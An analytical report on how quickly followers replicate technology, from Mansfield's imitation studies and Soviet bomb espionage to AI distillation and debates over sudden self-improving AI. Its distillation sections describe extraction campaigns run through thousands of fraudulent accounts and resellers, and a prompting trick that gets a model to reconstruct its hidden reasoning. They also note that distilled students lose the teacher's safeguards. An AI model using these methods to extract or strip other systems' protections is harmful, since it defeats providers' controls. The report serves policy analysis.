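Older technologies offer firmer evidence than Cottier's estimate that GPT-3 brought other laboratories' work forward by about 6 months, which is one analyst's guess about one model. Economists have asked companies how long the original product and the copy each took to develop, and historians have studied the records of the Soviet atomic bomb project, a very large copying effort. In ordinary industry, imitators needed about 70% of the innovator's time on average, but products varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

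### Imitation in ordinary industry

The main evidence comes from *Imitation Costs and Patents*, a 1981 study by the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. As Mansfield later explained in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they collected data on 48 new products from firms that made chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. They picked the firms more or less at random from the major ones in the north-eastern United States, and the products in the same way from those the firms had recently introduced. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated what imitation would take.

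Imitation cost covered applied research, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing. Imitation time ran from the start of the imitator's applied research until its product went on sale. Unlike the 23-month gap between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, it excluded any wait before the imitator started work.

On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long. For about half the products, however, imitation cost less than 40% or more than 90% as much, and for about half it took less than 40% as long or longer than the original. If the invented 36-month project from the start of this report had been one of these products, a copy would have taken about 25 months at the average ratio. In the middle half of cases it would have taken between 14 and 36 months, and in some others more than 36.

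For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, even though the copies were no better than the originals. Often this was because the innovator had more know-how, built up through long experience with related products, that its patents didn't reveal and its rivals couldn't easily get. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, traced much of the variation in cost to how much of the innovator's spending had gone on research, whether the product was a drug that needed regulatory approval, and whether it was a new use for a material on which another firm held the patent. The share spent on research plausibly matters because an imitator can skip some of the research but still has to pay for its own factory.

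Patents hindered imitation less than many people assume. Rivals imitated about 60% of patented innovations within four years. The firms' median estimate was that a patent raised the cost of imitation by 11%, though in prescription drugs it was about 30%. Two unpatented products would have been cheaper and quicker to imitate if they had been patented, because the innovator would have had to disclose information it had kept secret. Frontier AI companies also rely on this kind of secrecy.

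But industrial secrets don't last long. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year. Suppose an innovator needs 36 months to develop a product, and a rival hears of the project after 12 to 18 months, starts at once and takes 25 months to develop its own version. The rival's product then appears between month 37 and month 43, one to seven months after the original. Few rivals would react that fast, and one that did would have to start without a finished product to take apart.

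Putting leaked information to use can take longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, which uses citations to track how ideas spread, reports that the most common lag between firms is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Delays were shorter in early semiconductors. Segerstrom cites a 1971 study by Tilton in which Japanese firms began commercial production an average of one year after American firms made a discovery.

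Mansfield's ratios are the best base rate available, but they compare two different companies. An imitator with excellent engineers could have a low ratio even if it copied very little, and copying could save a weak imitator years and still leave it with a high ratio. The Soviet bomb is one of the few cases where anyone has tried to estimate how long the same project would have taken without copying.

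### What espionage saved the Soviet bomb project

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American project, and several other spies had been sending the Soviets secrets for years. Estimates of the time this saved range from about a year and a half to more than three years.

In *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that spying had saved the Soviet atomic programme at least 18 months, reasoning that it had spared the Soviets many false leads. For example, the United States had built three plants to enrich uranium, each using a different process, and one process, which Fuchs knew, had turned out far better than the others. The committee also judged that the American programme would have been at least 18 months further ahead if the Americans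 had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945.

*Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article on a history of the Soviet programme by David Holloway of Stanford University, reports that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. That implies the intelligence saved between 16 and 40 months, depending on the month in which the bomb would have been finished.

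The two estimates overlap, and they differ partly because the committee gave a minimum. The committee also knew little about the Soviet programme and had to use the American one as a stand-in, while Holloway had worked in Soviet archives and interviewed many of the participants. His findings undermine some of the committee's reasoning. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he explains that the Soviet Union, like the United States, pursued every path at once, and that it had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so whatever Fuchs revealed about enrichment did not supply its material. The committee also counted the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo among the four spies, although it conceded that he might have revealed nothing before he fled east in 1950, a year after the first Soviet test.

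Holloway still thinks the intelligence was very important. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, wrote that it had let his team skip many laborious stages of the work. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to study, so they learned about a basic problem with the material from Fuchs. Under pressure to finish quickly, Kurchatov and his chief weapons designer, Yulii Khariton, chose to copy the American plutonium bomb even though their own scientists had ideas for other designs.

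Soviet secrecy wasted some of the benefit of espionage. Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, so he suggested promising lines of research and let them repeat the work. The Soviets were also slow to use some of what they received. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it at first. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick.

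### What the Soviet Union still had to build

Stolen papers didn't give the Soviet Union the uranium it needed. In August 1945 the government didn't know where it would get enough, so it searched for deposits at home and in Eastern Europe. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 were prospecting or mining in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants.

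Engineers had to shut down the first Soviet plutonium reactor for a year. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, and the Soviet Union got one two years later than that, though still early enough to shock Washington.

One of the most useful things the Soviet Union took for its bomb programme was uranium. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. According to Khariton, Kurchatov said it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That year can't be added to the time saved by espionage, because different parts of the programme ran in parallel. If plutonium production set the date of the first test, an early copy of the bomb's design saved little time, and information about reactors saved much more.

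By Mansfield's measure, copying seems to have saved the Soviet Union no time. President Roosevelt gave the American programme its initial approval in October 1941, and the first test followed 45 months later. Stalin ordered an all-out effort on August 20, 1945, and his scientists needed 48 months, so the ratio of Soviet to American time was about 1.07. But the Soviet scientists were working in a country that the war had devastated. Compared with Holloway's dates for a Soviet programme without spies, 48 months was faster by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8.

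That comparison leaves out what the Soviet leaders learned from the destruction of Hiroshima. In May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, the bomb became the state's highest priority. Both estimates are for a history without the spies but with Hiroshima, so they don't measure how much time the Soviet Union saved by knowing for certain that a bomb would work.

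The hydrogen bomb shows what a strong team could do with that knowledge but without a stolen design. In 1948 the Soviet government set up two groups to study the idea and gave Fuchs's reports on American thinking to only one of them. The other group included the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whose design was the first the Soviet Union tested, in August 1953. Holloway knows of no evidence that it drew on intelligence. The Soviets tested a more powerful two-stage design in November 1955, three years after the Americans had tested theirs. They appear to have worked it out themselves, although American announcements and tests spurred them on. The delay was about a year shorter than for the atomic bomb, which they had copied, because by then they had the industry and the experience.

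### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, one of the two main American nuclear weapons laboratories, began testing how far a small country might get toward a nuclear weapon using only public sources. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified records of this project, the Nth Country Experiment. Livermore gave the task to two physicists with recent doctorates. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left in 1966. They could use public literature and the laboratory's computers, but not classified information.

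The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It took about three, though the physicists worked part-time and put in only about three person-years in total. The experiment ended in spring 1967, and its organisers judged the group's design credible.

To keep tacit knowledge from reaching the three physicists, the managers separated them from the weapons staff and let them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that facial expressions couldn't give anything away. James Frank, who edited the final report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Livermore selected its staff strictly, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The three noted that, unlike the wartime scientists, they knew a bomb was possible and had two more decades of published research.

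The experiment produced only a paper design, which nobody built or tested. *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) points out that designing a bomb is trivial compared with producing the nuclear material and assembling a device without dying. The experiment also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much time the public literature saved. It does show that a few well-trained newcomers could produce a design that experts found convincing, which is evidence against the view that such knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced designers.

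### Can documents replace experienced people?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case that documents alone are not enough. They drew on the history of how nuclear weapons spread and on designers' recollections to argue that weapons design depends on skill that people hold and that words, equations and diagrams don't capture. In their account, if all design work stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, the skill would disappear and the bomb would, in a limited sense, be uninvented. A later programme could still succeed, but it would partly have to invent the weapon again. A 1995 article in The Independent described reinvention as possible but much harder than most people think.

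The historian Michael Aaron Dennis accepts much of this but draws a weaker conclusion. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, he argues that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer.

Dennis's best example is Livermore, the laboratory that the United States founded in 1952. Its designers had access to everything that the older laboratory at Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing. The tests failed partly because Livermore was trying to make something new rather than simply copy. Pakistan may be a clearer case. According to news reports, China gave it a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and Dennis thinks this help hardly sped up its programme.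 If the reports are right, a shortage of material can't explain the delay, which makes a shortage of skill a more likely explanation.

Having skilled people doesn't seem to be enough either. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Fuchs himself worked in Britain after the war, while the Soviet Union had only his reports. Yet Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, more than three years after the Soviet Union. The United States had cut off official cooperation in 1946, and Britain never mobilised labour on anything like the Soviet scale.

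The skill a copier needs also changes with time. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often needed one of the inventor's former students, even though his group had published many papers about it. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first depended on one especially skilled technician in each laboratory. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into standard machines, so a new user now only needs to learn the machine. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is therefore strongest for a young technology that few people have practised, and it weakens as suppliers build the necessary skill into equipment.

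### How far the comparison with AI holds

Trained weights fit these precedents worst. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge, which says that it cannot be effectively stored or transferred by entirely impersonal means. Yet a file of weights carries the results of a great deal of skilled work. Downloading a model is like buying a DNA-copying machine for a laboratory, and Mansfield's ratio of 0.70 would be far too high for a group that does so.

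A project that trains its own model from published descriptions is much closer to Mansfield's imitators. Know-how made imitation expensive for one product in seven, and the judgement of engineers who have already trained a large model is a similar kind of know-how. A reasonable starting point for such a project is a ratio between 0.4 and 1.0, the range for the middle half of Mansfield's products. The fast copies of AlphaFold 2 and o1 don't refute this range, because nobody knows how long the same teams would have needed without the originals to copy.

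Several features of AI should push the ratio towards the low end. A failed training run wastes weeks of work and money, but it doesn't require a new factory, and most experiments use small models that a team can rerun within days. The follower can usually query the original model and compare answers. Public training software also helps AI developers the way standard machines helped people copy DNA, since each release includes fixes that engineers once had to discover for themselves.

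Meta's core team of 11 could train OPT-175B because other companies had already designed and made the chips and written much of the software. A project that can buy or rent all this avoids most of the work that occupied the Soviet Union's 600,000 people. A country that loses access to foreign chips and has to make its own is closer to the Soviet position. Knowing exactly how a rival trained its model helps such a country little until its chip factories work.

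Tacit knowledge can also matter after a project has copied a model. In cyberattacks or automated AI research, the model can do much of the work itself, because the work consists of writing and running software. In biology, a model can provide written expertise, but someone still has to do the laboratory work, where practical skill has often been the obstacle. So even if a project copies a model quickly, it may take longer before someone can use it to cause harm.

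## Training a model on a stronger model's answers

Mansfield's imitators could buy the original product and take it apart. An AI follower can go further and use the original model to generate training data for the copy. This is called distillation, and the stronger model is known as the teacher and the model trained on its answers as the student. Distillation mostly saves the follower the work of producing good data.

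### How a student learns from a teacher

The original technique, which Google researchers described in 2015, uses the teacher's probabilities. At every position in a text, a language model gives a probability to each token that could come next. The training software adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, by reducing

loss = −Σ p(teacher) × ln p(student)

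where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose there are only three, to which the teacher gives 70%, 20% and 10% and the student 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is

−(0.7 × ln 0.5 + 0.2 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.89

The loss is lowest, at about 0.80, when the student's percentages equal the teacher's. Training therefore corrects the student on every alternative at once at each position in the text.

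Training on a teacher's written answers gives the student less information than training on the teacher's probabilities for each possible token. A team collects questions, sends them to the teacher, discards answers that fail a check, and trains the student to predict the rest token by token. The student learns which token the teacher wrote, but not, for example, that the teacher gave another token a 20% chance.

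In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 bilingual examples, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne.

A teacher model can also help without writing answers for the student to copy. It can clean up existing text, score answers so the team can keep only the good ones, or create practice tasks. In reinforcement learning, it can grade the student's own attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude this way, to grade work against a rubric.

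An outsider with only paid access to a stronger model can collect its answers and have it grade data, but can't train another model to match its output probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies' interfaces don't give customers the information this requires. OpenAI and Anthropic also have contract terms that restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, but a determined follower can break them.

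Companies also withhold some of the text their models produce. OpenAI hid o1's step-by-step reasoning, and Google later hid Gemini's. Lambert thinks they probably feared distillation. Followers have looked for other ways to get this kind of reasoning. Anthropic found DeepSeek asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. The result may differ from the steps that produced the answer, but it can still be useful for training.

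### How much compute distillation saves

DeepSeek released the best-known set of student models with R1 in January 2025. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples, about 600,000 of them involving reasoning. Epoch AI describes the method as matching R1's output probabilities, but *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes ordinary fine-tuning on written samples. If the second description is correct, a paying customer could have done the same with R1's text.

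At about 5,000 tokens each, the samples come to 4 billion tokens. One pass through them with a 32-billion-parameter student takes

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Alibaba had already trained the underlying model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4,500 times as much.

The table shows results on three tests. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, MATH is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The last row gives scores for Alibaba's own assistant version of the 32-billion-parameter model, taken from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). *Olmo 3* also reports scores for DeepSeek's largest Qwen student that are within about two points of DeepSeek's figures, so the rows are roughly comparable.

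| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Ordinary Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 15.7% | 80.2% | 44.6% |

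On MATH, the smallest student beats the ordinary model, which is 21 times its size. On GPQA, the smallest student that beats it has 7 billion parameters, and the ordinary model is less than five times that size. Since the Qwen2.5 models were trained on similar amounts of text, these size ratios roughly indicate the differences in pre-training compute. Epoch AI found the same pattern, with compute savings of several-fold on GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude on MATH.

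The number of points gained doesn't explain the difference. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 12 points above the ordinary model on MATH and 17 points above it on GPQA. But an ordinary model that already scores 80% on MATH is close to the ceiling, where a great deal of extra compute buys few points. Suppose ten times the compute adds 5 points on MATH and 20 on GPQA (invented figures). Then 12 points on MATH are worth

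10^(12/5) ≈ 250

times as much compute, while 17 points on GPQA are worth only 10^(17/20) ≈ 7 times as much.

MATH and GPQA also test different abilities. Most MATH problems need familiar mathematics and careful steps, so a small model can do well once it learns to work longer. GPQA depends more on specialised facts, which take up room in a model's weights. The 1.5-billion-parameter student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH, but reaching that share on GPQA, where guessing earns 25%, took the 32-billion-parameter student. DeepSeek also built its two smallest students on versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, which inflates their MATH scores. For a capability that needs broad expert knowledge, such as help with biological weapons, the smaller saving on GPQA is the better guide.

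Even the GPQA figure includes the whole gain from turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model, not just the advantage of distillation over other training methods. A fairer test would compare distillation with reinforcement learning on the same small model. DeepSeek did this with a 32-billion-parameter model, which performed better after training on R1's solutions than after the amount of reinforcement learning DeepSeek gave it.

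Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, suggests how much training a developer can save across a wider range of tasks. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. It scored higher on MATH (96.2% against 95.4%) but lower on GPQA (57.5% against 67.3%). Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed, because better data selection and other improvements account for part of it. The bound is only approximate, because Alibaba may also have trained Qwen 3 on other models' outputs, in which case the comparison would hide some of the saving from distillation.

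OpenAI's "mini" models provide similar evidence. Their speed suggests they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual recall.

### Who pays for the teacher

These savings don't count the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek made its largest Qwen student by adding about 10²¹ FLOP of training to a base model that Alibaba had trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the teacher, R1, took another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone starting with neither model would have needed about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to make this student, nearly twice as much as for R1 alone.

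A follower can ignore the compute used to train the teacher, because others have already trained it. For the world as a whole, distillation saves compute only when many students share a teacher. If a hundred students learn from R1, each one's share of R1's training compute is 4 × 10²² FLOP, which is small compared with the compute used to train the base model. This difference between the follower's compute and the world's is also why researchers disagree about whether to count distilled models in estimates of efficiency. Distillation can help a follower reach a known capability sooner, but someone must first build a teacher that has it.

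Published costs can also leave out the cost of generating data. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training Olmo 3's largest model at $2.75 million, based on 1,024 chips running for 56 days, or about 1.4 million chip-hours, at $2 per chip-hour. Lambert reports that the project also used millions of chip-hours on a government supercomputer, along with cloud credits, to produce synthetic data. The hours aren't directly comparable because the chips differed, but the data may have taken as much computing as the training.

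The US government makes a similar complaint about DeepSeek. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls the company's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a dataset as large as R1's would cost about $40,000, which hardly changes the total. The research and computing that went into the teacher models cost far more, but DeepSeek would have had to pay for them only if it had built those models itself.

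### The accusations of 2026

On February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. They mainly targeted Claude's ability to code, use software tools and carry out long tasks by itself. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

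In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that the accusation covered 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day.

The three agencies' advisory, issued on September 8, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development. The agencies wrote that the companies had significantly shortened their development timelines, but didn't estimate by how much. They thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the advisory doesn't accuse Beijing of directing them.

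The advisory is weakest on DeepSeek. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 includes Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, both released after R1 came out in January 2025. They could have contributed to later updates, but not to the original R1 that came close to o1. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time, but the advisory doesn't show how much either contributed.

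The Chinese government rejected the accusations. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and accused Washington of double standards, since some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she hadn't read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

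*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models, so borrowing runs in both directions. But the makers of those models published the weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of service.

For an investigation published in November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They show that distillation spread from academic experiments into ordinary industry, where companies now develop software to automate it. Alibaba researchers, for example, used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it. Government documents encourage distillation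 as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but don't tell companies to copy American models.

Reuters also learned that American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation

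A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic says Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, also lists the talent of Chinese researchers and their access to restricted chips as reasons for those advances. It argues that cutting off the chips and the distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with at least several months when it was published. The paper doesn't estimate what stopping distillation alone would achieve.

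Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a research centre at Georgetown University, called distillation unlikely to be "the sole—or even primary—factor". She also said that public information doesn't show how much it contributes.

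Working from Anthropic's February numbers, Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them for MiniMax. The comparable fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion, so he thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model. He still wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in the companies' post-training, partly because working out how to use another model's answers is a research problem. Researchers have often seen a teacher model's outputs make a student model worse.

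His main reason is that reinforcement learning has to reward the model's own attempts. Generating them takes most of the compute. A follower can buy example solutions from a rival, but it must do the reinforcement learning itself.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, supports him. Before R1, DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting, and no worked solutions to imitate. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The experiment shows that a capable team can produce strong reasoning without copying a teacher's reasoning during post-training. It doesn't rule out every kind of borrowing, because the underlying model's ordinary training text may have included other models' answers.

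Distillation can still make reinforcement learning much faster to start. DeepSeek's software makes 16 attempts at each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If all 16 fail in the same way, it has nothing to strengthen. A model that solves a kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts has a

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

chance of at least one success in a group. If a teacher's examples first raise its success rate to one in 20, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%. A follower without a teacher could generate many more attempts and keep the few good ones, or pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies do. Both are possible, but they take more compute, money or time.

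The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's evidence shows that some followers thought Claude's answers were worth running thousands of false accounts to get. Lambert's argument is about the work those followers would still have to do themselves. Measuring how much of the catch-up is due to distillation would require training the same model with and without the American data, or observing what happens after followers lose access. No such comparison is public. Both sides also have a stake in the answer, since Anthropic competes with the accused companies and campaigns for export controls, and Lambert builds open models with synthetic data.

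On the present evidence, distillation substantially helps some followers, especially with coding and tool use. Those who claim it is the main cause of Chinese progress have not published evidence that establishes this.

### Where distillation stops working

A student model that only imitates its teacher's answers will rarely do better than the teacher on the same kind of task, though further training can take it past that point. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and credits much of this to internal distillation from Opus. But Anthropic could use Opus without restriction and combine its outputs with good data and fast experiments. A developer that wants to surpass another company's model by training on its answers needs comparable research of its own.

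The student's size sets another limit. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, and smaller students scored lower on all three tests. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

Skills also transfer poorly beyond the tasks the follower copies. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 79.5% on a programming benchmark, against 49.9% for the ordinary Qwen model. But on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, it scored only 23.8% against Qwen's 36.7%, and on a test of general chat it scored 26.2% against 81.9%. The student may have lacked these skills from the start, because DeepSeek trained it from the base model and skipped Alibaba's assistant training, but R1's samples didn't supply them.

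This limit affects dangerous capabilities in two ways. A teacher that refuses to answer questions about biological weapons gives the follower nothing to copy on that subject, so the follower has to combine general skills with knowledge from elsewhere. Teachers freely provide coding and tool use, which are ordinary commercial skills that are also useful in cyberattacks. A student can learn these skills without learning to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic therefore warns that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards.

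Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wants to stop the distillation of American AI models, but he wrote in April that distillers could make similar, cheaper products without replicating the models' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued distilled models' abilities might not hold up as companies got better at detecting distillation.

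As one countermeasure, the three agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

Companies can also withhold their best models. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected partners, which kept other followers from buying its answers. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months, nobody else can start distilling it during that time unless they gain illicit access. But withholding a model means giving up sales, and Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will soon stop offering paid access. Followers can also keep using answers they have already saved. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

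## Sudden discoveries and AI systems that do the research

Replication, distillation and cheaper training move a follower, usually gradually, towards a level that someone else has already reached. A new method could instead replace years of small improvements at once, and the team that found it might need little from earlier work. AI systems that do research could also speed up ordinary progress, so that dangerous capabilities arrive sooner even without a major discovery.

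### The argument for a compact discovery

In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated sudden AI progress on the blog Overcoming Bias. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) summarizes the kind of scenario Yudkowsky defended. A small team with very little compute builds a system that improves itself. Within days, weeks or months, the system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly everything. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could be enough. One of his reasons was that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design, yet only humans have science.

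Hanson thought minds are capable mainly because they contain a lot of knowledge and many specialised skills, which take many people a long time to build. He expected AI developers to trade and share them, as firms in other industries do, so that a team working alone would fall behind teams that borrowed. Farming and industry had each made the world economy grow much faster without letting one small group outgrow everyone else, and he expected the same of AI.

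Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, defends a version of Yudkowsky's scenario that doesn't depend on self-improvement. He argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it. His evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million similar units and can learn anything from vision to running a company. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so at least one powerful way of learning remains undiscovered.

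Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. He estimates that getting from the first clearly relevant results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of fast progress with language models, allows millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could use the method once it was known. He thinks all this is probably 5 to 25 years away.

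One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large profits at stake, but he points to exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that had gone unproved for more than 150 years when he wrote, despite a large prize. He argues that a problem can stay open that long and still have a simple answer. He does not expect language models to find the new method by themselves, because he thinks they will remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a software library.

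Critics also reply that a crude version of any new method would come first. It would waste compute and so need a large cluster, but it would already be useful, probably more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Similarly, evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's method presumably has many parts that help separately. However, engineers who copy a brain may not add the parts in the order they evolved. They may have nothing that works until the last part is in place, like someone copying a steam engine piece by piece.

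The two views lead to different predictions, which the table compares with the record of language models.

| | Compact discovery | Many shared parts | Language models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to a new level | Possibly a small, obscure team | Developers who combine everyone's advances | Large, well-funded companies |
| Compute needed | Little | Much, and growing | Much, and growing |
| Warning | Months, or none | Years of improving products | Years of improving products, with some jumps |
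| Leader's margin | Possibly decisive | Small | Usually months |
| Copying | Very fast once the idea leaks | Gradual and partial | A few months to two years in the best-documented cases |

The record looks much more like what Hanson predicted than what Yudkowsky did. Hanson was less right about where the knowledge would come from. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, whereas language models learn such facts from text through one general method. The record is weak evidence against Byrnes's view, because he expects the sudden change only after someone moves beyond language models.

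### What past discoveries needed

If the most valuable methods show their benefit only in large training runs, a small team is unlikely to find one. A group at the University of Chicago's XLab examined this in a study that Epoch AI presented in 2025. The researchers sorted past advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances help both small and large models. Compute-dependent advances help large models but do little for small ones, or even harm them.

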